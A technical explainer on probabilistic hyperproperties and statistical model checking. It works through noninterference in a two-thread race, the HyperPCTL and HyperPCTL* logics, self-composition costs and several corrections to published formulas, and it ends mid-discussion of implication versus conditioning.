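# Probabilistic hyperproperties and statistical model checking, from Markov chains to language models

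## What is a probabilistic hyperproperty, and why check it by sampling?

A probabilistic hyperproperty is a requirement on a system with random behaviour that compares or bounds probabilities over several separate runs of the system. For example, a system might be required to keep its secret key from affecting how likely each public response is. Checking this means comparing runs with different keys. The idea comes from computer security, where it captures leaks that show up only in statistics. Researchers in formal verification, which establishes whether a system meets a mathematically stated requirement, have since developed logics for expressing these requirements and algorithms for checking them. Statistical model checking is one family of these algorithms. It uses a sample of runs to decide whether a requirement holds, and bounds the probability that the decision is wrong.

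### Traces, trace properties and hyperproperties

A trace, or run, is one complete execution of a system, recorded as a sequence of states. A state can include any relevant information, such as the values of a program's variables or the message it has just sent. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all traces it can produce. It represents a run that stops as an infinite trace that repeats the last state forever, so finite runs don't need separate treatment.

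Many classical requirements apply to each trace separately. One example is that a program must not write to the network after reading from a file. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it when all its traces are in that set. A single run in which the program reads from a file and then writes to the network is therefore enough to reject the program.

Other requirements cannot be judged one trace at a time. Suppose that a service must answer within one second on average, over all its executions. Whether a run with a five-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. Noninterference, a confidentiality policy that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A trace is therefore acceptable only if the system also has a second trace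 with the same public events but without the secret commands. To cover such requirements, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of all the systems that a policy allows. A system satisfies the hyperproperty when its full set of traces is on the list.

Removing behaviours from a system can break a hyperproperty, but it can never break a trace property, since the traces that remain were all permitted before. In an example from the same work, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and nothing fixes which of the three it picks. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so they don't reveal h. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs h and so reveals the secret, even though every remaining trace was possible before.

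If the original system picks each of its three options with probability 1/3, its output matches the secret with probability 2/3. The set of possible outputs still doesn't depend on h, but their frequencies do, so an observer who can watch repeated runs will find the secret. Probabilistic hyperproperties have a separate theory because they depend on how often behaviors occur, as well as on which behaviors are possible.

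### Markov chains and temporal formulas

The standard model of a random system in this field is the discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, a probability for each step from one state to another, and labels for the facts true in each state. The probabilities of the steps out of any state add up to 1 and depend on that state alone. In snakes and ladders, for example, the square a player reaches next depends only on the present square and the die. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) defines the probability of a finite stretch of a run as the product of the probabilities of its steps.

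Statements about the course of a run need a notation for time, and temporal logic supplies it. Three operators carry most of the work here:

- "Eventually φ" (written ◇φ) holds on a run if φ is true at some point along it. Example: the server eventually answers.
- "Always φ" (□φ) holds if φ is true at every point. Example: the number of open connections always stays below 100.
- "φ until ψ" (φ U ψ) holds if ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true at every point before that. Example: the door stays locked until someone enters the code.

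The third operator, "until", can define the other two. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "eventually not φ" is false. Such a formula is either true or false on any one run, so on a Markov chain it has some probability of being true on a random run. Older probabilistic logics compare such a probability with a fixed number, as in "the server eventually answers with probability at least 0.99". A probabilistic hyperproperty can compare two such probabilities with each other.

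Probabilistic noninterference is the standard example, and for a program with a secret input h and a public output l it reads:

Pr(eventually the program has stopped with l = v, starting from h) = Pr(eventually the program has stopped with l = v, starting from h′)

for all secret values h and h′ and every public value v. The requirement does not ask for the public values to be equally likely among themselves. A program that ends with l = 1 in nine runs out of ten satisfies it, provided that the nine-in-ten holds for every secret. Clarkson and Schneider state a stronger version, in which the whole sequence of public events must have the same probability and not merely the final value.

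### A race between two threads

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, open their account of a logic for such requirements with a program that has been a stock example in the security literature. It consists of two threads, that is, two sequences of instructions that share the same memory and take turns:

```
thread 1:   while h > 0 do { h := h − 1 };  l := 2
thread 2:   l := 1
```

The input h is secret and the final value of l is public. A scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. We assume it is fair, meaning that it picks each thread with probability 1/2 while both have steps left. Once one thread finishes, the other runs alone. The later assignment to l overwrites the earlier one, so the program ends with l = 1 exactly when thread 1 finishes before thread 2 takes its only step.

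For h = 0, thread 1 has two steps. It tests whether h > 0, finds that it is not, and sets l to 2. Thread 2's assignment can fall before, between or after these steps, which gives three possible runs:

| Order of steps | Probability | Final value of l |
|---|---|---|
| l := 1, test, l := 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| test, l := 1, l := 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2 |
| test, l := 2, l := 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 |

The program ends with l = 1 with probability 1/4 and with l = 2 with probability 3/4.

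A larger secret makes thread 1 longer. Each pass through the loop costs one test and one subtraction, so h passes take 2h steps. After them come a last test, which fails, and the assignment l := 2. That makes 2h + 2 steps, and the scheduler has to choose thread 1 every time, so

Pr(final l = 1) = (1/2)^(2h+2).

For h = 1 this is 1/16. For h = 5 thread 1 has twelve steps, so the probability is 1/4096, which leaves 4095/4096 for l = 2. These are the figures Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give for h = 0 and h = 5, and they hold only if each loop test counts as a separate step. If tests didn't count as steps, thread 1 would have h + 1 steps, and the probabilities for h = 0 and h = 5 would be 1/2 and 1/64. Either way the distribution of l depends on h, so the program violates probabilistic noninterference.

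No single trace gives the program away. Both final values are possible for every h, so nobody can point to a run and say that it should not have happened. One can go further and build a secure system out of exactly the same traces. Let a different scheduler flip one fair coin at the start. On heads it runs thread 1 to its end and then thread 2; on tails it inserts thread 2's assignment at a randomly chosen earlier point. Every order of steps that was possible under the fair scheduler is possible here, and no others are, yet l ends at 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the secret. The two systems differ only in how often each run occurs. (To keep such cases inside a theory of trace sets, Clarkson and Schneider write the step probabilities into the states themselves.)

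Security researchers call the weaker requirement, which concerns only what can happen, possibilistic noninterference. *Noninterfering Schedulers* (Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow) uses this same race to explain the requirement's weakness, which is that an attacker can run the program many times and collect statistics. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, had earlier devised a type system, a set of rules applied to the program text, that guarantees possibilistic noninterference. They found that programs that pass it can still leak through timing when the scheduler is random.

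Suppose that someone attacking the race knows h to be either 0 or 5 and can run the program twenty times with the same secret. The attacker guesses 0 if l = 1 turns up at least once and 5 otherwise. If h is 0, the chance that l = 1 never turns up is (3/4)^20, about 0.3 per cent. If h is 5, the chance that it turns up at all is just under 20/4096, about 0.5 per cent. The guess is therefore wrong less than one per cent of the time in either case. Even a single run with l = 1 is evidence that h is 0, because that result is 1024 times as likely under h = 0 as under h = 5. An attacker has to know those two probabilities to use it as evidence.

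### Exact and statistical checking

The calculation with 2h + 2 steps is a small example of exact model checking. It derived the probability of the outcome for any secret from a complete description of the system, namely the program text and the scheduler's probabilities. Software does the same for larger systems by solving equations over all the states of a Markov chain. In their tutorial *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, Legay and Viswanathan (2009) say that this approach is highly accurate and has mature tools, but that it uses a lot of memory, works only for certain classes of systems (typically those with finitely many states) and is hard to distribute over many machines.

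Hyperproperties make the memory problem worse. To compare two runs, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's exact algorithm combines two copies of the system into a larger one, whose states are pairs of the original states. This construction is called self-composition. If the original chain has a million states, comparing two runs requires a chain with 10¹² states, and comparing three requires 10¹⁸.

The attacker with the twenty runs used a much simpler method. Knowing how the program works helped in choosing a good guessing rule, but a tester who can only set h, run the program and read l could still estimate the two frequencies and find them far apart. Statistical model checking turns this into a procedure. Legay and Viswanathan compare each run to one flip of a coin with an unknown bias, because a run either satisfies a temporal formula or does not. Checking whether the formula's probability exceeds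 a threshold then means testing whether the bias does, which statisticians have long known how to do from a finite number of flips. When a requirement relates several runs, the checker either treats each starting condition as a separate coin or evaluates a pair of runs together as a single flip.

The checker returns a verdict with an error bound. The user sets in advance how often it may accept a system that fails the requirement and how often it may reject one that meets it, and the checker draws enough runs to stay within these limits. But if the true probability is extremely close to the threshold, no practical number of runs is enough to determine which side it is on. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) follows common practice and assumes that the probability lies outside a band around the threshold, called the indifference region, and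 its error bound depends on this assumption. The race shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. For h = 5 and h = 6, the probabilities of l = 1 are 1/4096 and 1/16384, which differ by less than 0.0002. An exact checker reports a violation, but a sampling checker would need many thousands of runs to detect it, and a user may well prefer to ignore so small a difference.

The number of runs needed for sampling hardly depends on the size of the system. Wang and colleagues tested their checker on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group learn whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning which one. The Markov chain has at least 2^100 states with 100 participants and at least 2^1000 with 1000, too many for any computer to store. At the same precision, the checker took about 1000 runs for the smaller group and about 1100 for the larger one, and finished within a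 few seconds. It gave the right answer every time for the smaller group and in 98 per cent of trials for the larger one, close to the 99 per cent it was set to achieve.

The sampled runs must be independent, or the bound means little. Legay and Viswanathan warn that giving parallel machines different seeds for their random number generators is not sufficient to ensure this. Every choice in the system must also have a definite probability. If the scheduler in the race made its choices without fixed probabilities, there would be no single distribution to sample from. Finally, a tester can observe only a finite part of a run, so sampling suits properties like "the program stops with l = 1" better than "the server never fails".

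A language model is a random system that produces traces. It generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the prefix, which is the prompt and everything generated so far, and the software around it draws the next token from that distribution. The probabilities depend on the whole prefix, but a state may contain its own history, so the prefix can serve as the state. Exact checking over such states is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. But anyone who can submit the same prompt repeatedly can still collect runs. Whether changing the name in a loan application alters the probability of a refusal is a question of the same form as whether h alters the probability of l = 1.

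## How does HyperPCTL compare the probabilities of separate runs?

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour proposed HyperPCTL in 2018 as an extension of PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), an older logic that can only compare a probability with a fixed number. HyperPCTL names several states, starts an independent random run from each, and allows arithmetic on the resulting probabilities. According to Dobe's *Verification of Probabilistic Hyperproperties on Markov Models* (2024), it was the first logic for probabilistic hyperproperties.

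### Grammar

The logic has state formulas ψ, which are true or false, probability expressions p, which are numbers, and path formulas φ, which are true or false on a given run. The grammar defines them in terms of one another, with a vertical bar for "or":

```
state formula            ψ ::= ∀σ.ψ | ∃σ.ψ | true | a_σ | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | p ∼ p
probability expression   p ::= P(φ) | c | p + p | p − p | p · p
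path formula             φ ::= ○ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ U[k₁,k₂] ψ
```

The variable σ stands for a state, ∀σ means "for every state σ", and ∃σ means "for some state σ". The formula a_σ holds when the run that began in σ is now in a state with label a. The subscript lets one formula refer to several runs. P(φ) is the probability that φ holds, c is a rational number, and ∼ is any of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. The path formula ○ψ ("next ψ") means that ψ holds after one step. The bounded until, U[k₁,k₂], also requires the second formula to hold at some step between k₁ and k₂. "Eventually", "always", "or" and "implies" are abbreviations. In a complete formula, each variable must have a quantifier that introduces it.

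For example, the formula ∀σ₁.∃σ₂. P(◇a_σ₁) = P(◇b_σ₂) means that for every state σ₁ there is a state σ₂ such that the probability of eventually reaching a state labeled a from σ₁ equals the probability of eventually reaching a state labeled b from σ₂.

The quantifiers range over all states of the chain, including those that occur only in the middle of a run. Most useful formulas therefore begin with a guard that restricts them to initial states. For the race between two threads, noninterference on the final value of l becomes:

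∀σ.∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) ⇒ P(◇(end ∧ l=1)_σ) = P(◇(end ∧ l=1)_σ′), and likewise for l=2.

The label "end" marks states in which both threads have finished. Without it, the program with the race would satisfy the formula, because both assignments happen on every run. Whatever the secret is, l is 1 at some point and 2 at some point with probability 1. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give a shorter version of the formula without either label, although their explanation of it refers to termination.

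### Self-composition and semantics

To give P(φ) a meaning when φ mentions several runs, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use self-composition. For n copies of a chain M with state set S, this gives a Markov chain Mⁿ whose states are all lists (s₁, …, sₙ) of n states from S. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps:

Pⁿ((s₁, …, sₙ), (s₁′, …, sₙ′)) = P(s₁, s₁′) · … · P(sₙ, sₙ′).

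A list has the label aᵢ exactly when its i-th state has the label a. If s moves to t with probability 0.5 and s′ moves to t′ with probability 0.2, the pair (s, s′) moves to (t, t′) with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the copies move independently. All copies step at the same time, a restriction that *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2023) addresses.

The semantics evaluates a formula against a list of states, which starts out empty and grows by one state with each quantifier:

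- ∀σ.ψ holds for (s₁, …, sₙ) if ψ holds for (s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁) whichever state one appends as sₙ₊₁. Each a_σ in ψ then becomes aₙ₊₁, so that it refers to the new copy. For ∃σ.ψ, one suitable state is enough.
- The formula aᵢ holds if the i-th state in the list has label a. "True", "and" and "not" have their usual meanings.
- P(φ) is the probability that φ holds on a random run of Mⁿ from the current list. Constants, sums, differences and products have their ordinary values, and p₁ ∼ p₂ holds if the two numbers stand in that relation.
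- ○ψ holds on a run of Mⁿ if ψ holds for the list reached after one step. ψ₁ U ψ₂ has the same meaning as on a single run, with lists in place of states. For the bounded until, the position of the ψ₂ list must also lie between k₁ and k₂.

The last two clauses allow events that involve several runs at once. P(◇(a_σ ∧ a_σ′)) is the probability that the two copies at some point have label a at the same step. Suppose every run has label a exactly once, at step 1 or step 2 with equal probability. Each copy reaches a with probability 1, but both reach it at the same step with probability 1/2.

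### A worked example

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate the semantics with a chain of seven states, two of which, s₀ and s₁, have the label "init". The formula is

∀σ.∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) ⇒ P(◇a_σ) = P(◇a_σ′),

or in words, all initial states have the same chance of eventually reaching a.

From s₀ the chain moves directly to a state with label a with probability 0.4. With probability 0.2 it moves to an intermediate state, from which it reaches a with probability 0.2. Its remaining moves never lead to a. From s₁ the direct move has probability 0.3 and the move to an intermediate state has probability 0.7, again followed by a with probability 0.2. This gives:

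- from s₀: 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.44
- from s₁: 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44

The two quantifiers range over 7 · 7 = 49 pairs of states. In 45 of them, at least one state is not initial, so the guard is false and the implication holds. Of the other four, (s₀, s₀) and (s₁, s₁) compare a state with itself, and the remaining two compare 0.44 with 0.44, so the chain satisfies the formula.

The formula requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal. If the first move from s₁ had probabilities 0.29 and 0.71, the total would be 0.432 and the formula would be false. Probability expressions allow subtraction, so one can replace the equality with P(◇a_σ) − P(◇a_σ′) ≤ τ for a chosen tolerance τ. The quantifiers cover each pair in both orders, so this bounds the absolute difference.

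### Noninterference and bisimulation

The formula for the race looks only at the final output. For systems that produce public output throughout a run, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give a stepwise formula, in which l is now a label that a public observer can see:

∀σ.∀σ′. (l_σ ∧ l_σ′) ⇒ P(□(P(○l_σ) = P(○l_σ′))) = 1.

The formula means that if the system runs from any two states that show l, then with probability 1 the two runs are equally likely at every moment to show l at the next step.

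This is sufficient for noninterference but much stronger than necessary. For example, suppose a lamp is on at first, and a fair coin then decides whether it stays on forever or goes off forever. This system has no secret, so nothing can leak. But if two copies start in the same initial state, with probability 1/2 one lamp stays on and the other goes off. From then on, the lamp that stayed on shows l at the next step with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, so the formula is false. The formula can hold only if the chance of seeing l at the next step never depends on how the run has gone so far.

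Probabilistic bisimulation avoids this difficulty if one states it for single steps. It is a way of grouping states so that no observer can tell the members of a group apart. Suppose that S₁, …, Sₖ are the groups, and give each state in Sᵢ an extra label gᵢ. The grouping is a bisimulation if states in the same group have the same ordinary labels and the same probability of moving into each group. In HyperPCTL:

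∀σ.∀σ′. for each i: (gᵢ_σ ∧ gᵢ_σ′) ⇒ same labels ∧ for each j: P(○gⱼ_σ) = P(○gⱼ_σ′).

The formula means that whenever two states belong to the same group, they have the same labels and the same probability of entering each group at the next step. "Same labels" abbreviates a conjunction of a_σ ⇔ a_σ′ over all labels a. The published formula wraps the last condition in P(□ …) = 1, as the noninterference formula does, and the lamp fails it for the same reason. The wrapper isn't needed, because the quantifiers already cover every pair of states that two runs could reach. Without the wrapper, the lamp satisfies the formula, with its initial state, "on forever" and "off forever" as three separate groups.

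Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour note that most methods for proving probabilistic noninterference establish a bisimulation with respect to the public labels. If starting states that differ only in the secret are bisimilar, such a proof shows that the secret doesn't affect the probabilities of whole sequences of public events.

### Privacy and causation

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a query. Changing the record may multiply the probability of any set of results by at most e^ε, where ε is a chosen privacy parameter. This too compares two starting states. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.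 Someone who did it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3.

Dobe uses the example to ask which coins would achieve ln 2. One answer is a first coin that calls for the truth one time in three and a fair second coin. The probability of answering "yes" is then 2/3 if the true answer is yes and 1/3 if it is no.

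For probabilistic causation, the basic formula requires P(c_σ U e_σ) to be greater than P(¬c_σ′ U e_σ′). The effect e must be more likely when the cause c is present until e occurs than when c is absent until then. The formula also needs a guard to exclude any state σ′ where e has already occurred, because the second probability would be 1 there and no probability can exceed it. Even with the guard, a correlation can satisfy the formula without being causal. For example, a storm is more likely after a barometer falls, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour add a condition to exclude common causes, such as a drop in air pressure, that account for both events.

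### The model-checking algorithm

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm takes a finite Markov chain and a formula with n quantifiers, and works outwards from the formula's innermost parts.

1. Rename the variables σ₁, …, σₙ and build the self-composition Mⁿ.
2. For each basic formula a_σᵢ, mark every list whose i-th state has label a. For "and" and "not", combine the marks already made.
3. For each comparison p₁ ∼ p₂, compute both numbers for every list, and mark the lists for which the comparison is true.
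4. For ∃σᵢ.ψ, mark a list if replacing its i-th state by some state of the chain produces a list already marked with ψ. For ∀σᵢ.ψ, every replacement must do so.
5. At the end every variable has a quantifier, so the truth of the whole formula no longer depends on the list. Either all lists have its mark or none do, and the algorithm returns true or false accordingly.

Most of the numerical work is in step 3. For ○ψ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of moving to a list marked with ψ. For ψ₁ U ψ₂, it solves a system of linear equations with one unknown xₛ per list s. The unknown is 1 if ψ₂ holds for s, and 0 if neither formula holds for s or if s cannot reach a list that satisfies ψ₂. Otherwise, it is the average of the successors' unknowns, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them. In the worked example, the equation for the intermediate state gives x = 0.2, so the equation for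 s₀ gives x₀ = 0.4 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.44.

The printed pseudocode for the bounded until needs a correction. For each step i from k₁ to k₂, it computes the probability that ψ₂ holds at step i after ψ₁ has held at all earlier steps, then adds these probabilities. It may therefore count a run more than once if ψ₂ holds at several of these steps. For example, a single state that satisfies both formulas and loops forever would get a "probability" of 3 for the interval [0,2]. The fix is to count each run only at the first step in the interval where ψ₂ holds and ψ₁ has held at all earlier steps.

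### Cost

The self-composition has |S|ⁿ states, where |S| is the number of states in the original chain. For a chain of 1,000 states:

| Quantifiers | States in the product | Memory for one probability per state, at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 1,000² = 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| n = 3 | 1,000³ = 1 billion | 8 gigabytes |

The number of transitions also multiplies. If every original state has two successors, a pair of states has four and a triple has eight, so the product has 4 million transitions for n = 2 and 8 billion for n = 3.

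Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour state that the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain for a fixed formula, since n is then a constant. The degree of the polynomial grows with the number of quantifiers. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard in that number. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem.

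The proof uses a chain with two states, each looping to itself, and only one labeled x. Choosing a state for σᵢ then means choosing "true" or "false" for a variable xᵢ. Any logical statement of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that …" becomes a HyperPCTL formula about this chain, and deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. The hardness therefore comes from alternating quantifiers, not probability. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm needs memory exponential in n, and they left open whether polynomial memory would suffice.

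In practice the size of the product matters more than this theorem, because noninterference, bisimulation and differential privacy need only two quantifiers. Many formulas don't need the full product. P(◇a_σ) depends on only one copy of the chain, so one can solve for its value at every state of the original chain, with 1,000 unknowns rather than a million, and then compare the values in pairs. Zaman, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *HyperPCTL Model Checking by Probabilistic Decomposition*, break the self-composed chain into variants of the original one. They report that this is much faster than building the full product.

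### HyperProb and rewards

*HyperProb* (Dobe, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that translates the model and the formula into constraints for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. The tool also accepts models in which some choices have no given probability. The table shows the largest model from each case study, with total times on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

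| Case study | States | Transitions | Earlier prototype | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thread race, secrets 10 and 20 | 45 | 108 | 13,893 s | 20 s |
| Timing attack on encryption | 180 | 460 | timed out | 1,378 s |
| Password comparison | 234 | 514 | timed out | 3,000 s |
| Simulating a die with coins | 20 | 1,110 | timed out | 59 s |

Much of HyperProb's improvement over the prototype came from leaving out irrelevant combinations of states. For a model with six states and two quantifiers, the prototype encoded a label on one copy once for each of the 36 pairs of states, whereas HyperProb encodes it once for each of the six states. Even so, checking the largest model, which has only 234 states, takes 50 minutes. These times are a poor guide to how long plain Markov chains take to check. The race has a fair scheduler and so no open choices. It has only 45² = 2,025 pairs, and 19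 of its 20 seconds went into writing the constraints. A solver like Z3 is more useful in the other three case studies, where it has to search through the open choices.

A program can produce each output with the same probability for every secret and still leak the secret through its running time. To cover such cases, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Rewards* (Dobe, Wilke et al., 2022) extends HyperPCTL with rewards, numbers that accumulate along a run and can represent time or energy. The extended formulas can compare these totals between runs. Applications include countermeasures against timing attacks, robot path planning and the time a distributed system needs to recover from a fault. Each copy in the self-composition keeps its own total, so the number of states still grows as |S|ⁿ. For larger systems, Dobe used statistical model checking with a related logic whose formulas apply to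 sampled traces.

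## How do the logics that quantify over random paths differ?

HyperPCTL formulas have variables for states but not for the random runs, or paths, that start from them. This suits an algorithm that has a full list of states, but a sampling checker has only runs. For their sampling checker, Wang and colleagues designed HyperPCTL*, a logic whose variables stand for whole paths, an idea taken from HyperLTL, an older logic without probabilities.

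### Drawing paths by name

Apart from one clause, the grammar of HyperPCTL* is:

```
formula                  φ ::= a_π | φ_π | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | φ U[≤k] φ | p ∼ p
probability expression   p ::= P^(π₁,…,πₙ)(φ) | f(p, …, p)
```

The operator P^(π₁,…,πₙ) draws n independent paths and names them π₁ to πₙ. Its value is the probability that φ is true of them. The formula a_π holds if path π is now in a state with label a, and ○ and U move all paths forward together. Paths start from the chain's single initial state by default. The form φ_π ties φ to the path π, so that a P inside φ draws its paths from the state that π has reached. The function f can be any elementary function, including division and logarithms, so formulas can contain ratios and entropies. (The omitted clause applies P directly to a number. The published semantics then asks whether the number is true, which has no clear meaning.)

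HyperPCTL allows only state formulas on either side of "until", whereas HyperPCTL* allows any formula there. Wang and colleagues use this freedom to require that, in a cache that replaces its contents at random, a window of T accesses is more likely to have no misses than exactly one. A miss is a request for an item that the cache doesn't hold. Expressing "exactly one miss" requires combining statements about T different steps inside a single probability operator P, which HyperPCTL's grammar doesn't allow.

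Three constructions distinguish the logic from PCTL and other probabilistic logics that cannot relate several runs:

- **One probability over several paths.** P^(π₁,π₂)(a_π₁ U a_π₂) > p means that if one draws two paths, the chance that the first has label a until the second has it is greater than p.
- **Arithmetic on probabilities.** P^π₁(◇a_π₁) + P^π₂(□a_π₂) > p adds the chance that a path eventually has label a to the chance that a path always has it. Each term depends on one path only.
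- **Nested probabilities.** P^π₁(P^π₂(a_π₁ U a_π₂) > p₁) > p₂ first fixes a path π₁ and asks whether more than a share p₁ of all paths π₂ fit it. The formula is true if this happens for more than a share p₂ of the paths π₁.

Each construction needs its own statistical test, which a later section describes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the first construction with the formula

P^(π₁,π₂)(a_π₁ ∧ a_π₂ ∧ ◇(b_π₁ ∧ b_π₂)) > 1/6.

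Both paths must start in a state with label a, and at some step both must have label b. On the paper's example chain this has probability 1/4, so the formula is true. A simple chain gives the same value. Its initial state has label a, and a fair coin sends the run either to a state with label b or to one without it. The run then stays in that state forever. Each path reaches b with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so both reach it with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. If the formula had π₁ in all four places, it would describe a single path and the probability would be 1/2.

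### From "for all" and "exists" to probabilities

Clarkson and several co-authors introduced HyperLTL in 2014. *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016) defines a HyperLTL formula as a string of quantifiers over traces followed by a body without quantifiers. Each quantifier is either ∀π ("for every trace π of the system") or ∃π ("for some trace π"). The body is an ordinary temporal formula, except that every label carries the name of a trace.

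Possibilistic noninterference for the race between two threads can be written as

∀π.∀π′.∃π″. (h_π″ = h_π′) ∧ ◇(end_π ∧ end_π″ ∧ l_π″ = l_π).

For any two runs π and π′, there must be a third run that starts with the secret of π′ and ends with the output of π. The race satisfies this condition because both outputs are possible for every secret. Whether a HyperLTL formula holds depends only on the set of traces, so none can distinguish the race from the secure system, which produces the same traces with different frequencies.

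Part of HyperPCTL* is in effect a probabilistic HyperLTL, in which the body φ of a HyperLTL formula goes under the probability operator P instead of under path quantifiers. The formula P^(π₁,π₂)(φ) > c means that a random pair of paths satisfies φ with probability greater than c.

"For all" is a stronger requirement than "with probability 1". In an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, heads turns up eventually with probability 1, but not on every trace, because one trace contains only tails. A single P also cannot replace "for all π there is a π′", because it draws the two paths independently, while the quantifiers let π′ depend on π. The nested formula P^π(P^π′(φ) > 0) = 1 comes closer. It means that for almost every path π, a randomly drawn π′ has a positive probability of satisfying φ together with π.

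The order of nesting also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that P^π₁(P^π₂(φ) > c₂) > c₁ changes its meaning if π₁ and π₂ are swapped in the quantifiers but not in φ, although they give no numbers. Suppose that a job finishes at step 1 in 20 per cent of runs and at step 2 in the rest. Let φ be ◇(done_π₁ ∧ ¬done_π₂), which means "π₁ finishes before π₂", with c₂ = 0.5 and c₁ = 0.1.

- With π₁ outside, the formula asks whether more than 10 per cent of runs beat more than half of all runs. A run that finishes at step 1 beats 80 per cent of runs, and 20 per cent of runs finish then, so the formula is true.
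- With π₂ outside, it asks whether more than 10 per cent of runs lose to more than half of all runs. Even a slow run loses to only 20 per cent of runs, so no run qualifies and the formula is false.

The plain pair probability P^(π₁,π₂)(φ) is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, in whichever order one lists the two paths.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, by Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, proposes the logic PHL for systems in which some choices have no given probability. PHL quantifies over schedulers as well as traces.

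### Which logic can express more?

The older logic PCTL* extends PCTL by letting temporal operators nest freely. Wang and colleagues show that HyperPCTL* can express everything PCTL* can. The translation names the random path that each P operator in PCTL* quantifies over implicitly.

To show that the reverse fails, they use a chain that moves from its initial state to one of three final states, each with probability 1/3. On this chain the ratio P^π₁(◇(a_π₁ ∧ b_π₁)) / P^π₂(◇b_π₂) is 1/2, while a single PCTL* probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The claim is plausible, since PCTL* can compare a probability only with fixed numbers. But one chain cannot prove it, because the ratio formula is either true or false on that chain, and PCTL* can express both constants. A proof would have to show that no PCTL* formula agrees with the ratio formula on all chains.

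Wang and colleagues' comparison of HyperPCTL* with HyperPCTL is confusing. They write that neither logic subsumes the other in general, then immediately state a theorem that HyperPCTL* strictly subsumes HyperPCTL on Markov chains. Both statements can be true if they concern different questions.

The first is right if one formula has to work for every chain. HyperPCTL does not allow one "until" directly inside another, as in P^(π₁,π₂,π₃)(a_π₁ U (b_π₂ U c_π₃)). HyperPCTL* has no quantifier over states, and its paths start from one initial state, so its formulas cannot refer to states unreachable from that state. HyperPCTL's ∀σ covers those states too.

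The theorem makes sense if one may write a new formula for each chain. Its translation adds an initial state to the model that moves to each of the |S| original states with probability 1/|S|, then replaces "there is a state s" in the formula with an "or" that has one term per state. For a chain of 1,000 states, one quantifier becomes 1,000 terms and two become a million. A tester who wants to compare two or three particular secrets can list them by hand and doesn't need the general translation.

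The printed translation also has the wrong threshold. To express that two paths from the same state s satisfy a formula with probability greater than p, it requires that both paths first move to s and then satisfy the formula with probability greater than p/|S|. Two independent paths both move to s with probability 1/|S|², so the threshold should be p/|S|². With ten states and p = 0.2, the printed version would require two paths from s to satisfy the formula with probability greater than 2, which is impossible.

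### Implication is not conditioning

In HyperPCTL, the formula for noninterference has its guard outside P, so the guard selects the starting states before anyone computes a probability. Wang and colleagues' version puts the secret inside. In their program, h is not an input. The first step of each run sets it to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Their requirement for the output l = 0 is

P^π₁(○(h=0)_π₁ ⇒ ◇(end ∧ l=0)_π₁) ≈ P^π₂(○(h=1)_π₂ ⇒ ◇(end ∧ l=0)_π₂),

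where ≈ means equal up to a tolerance τ. They explain it as a comparison between runs with h = 0 and runs with h = 1.

The formula computes something else, because an implication is true whenever its premise is false. On the left, every run with h = 1 counts as a success, whatever its output. The left side is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 · Pr(l=0 given h=0),

and the right side is the same with h = 1. The two halves cancel in the subtraction, so a gap g between the conditional probabilities shows up as g/2. For example, suppose that the race between two threads draws its secret from 0 and 5 with equal probability:

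| | h = 0 | h = 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of l = 1 given h | 0.2500 | 0.0002 | 0.2498 |
| Probability that "this h implies l = 1" | 0.6250 | 0.5001 | 0.1249 |

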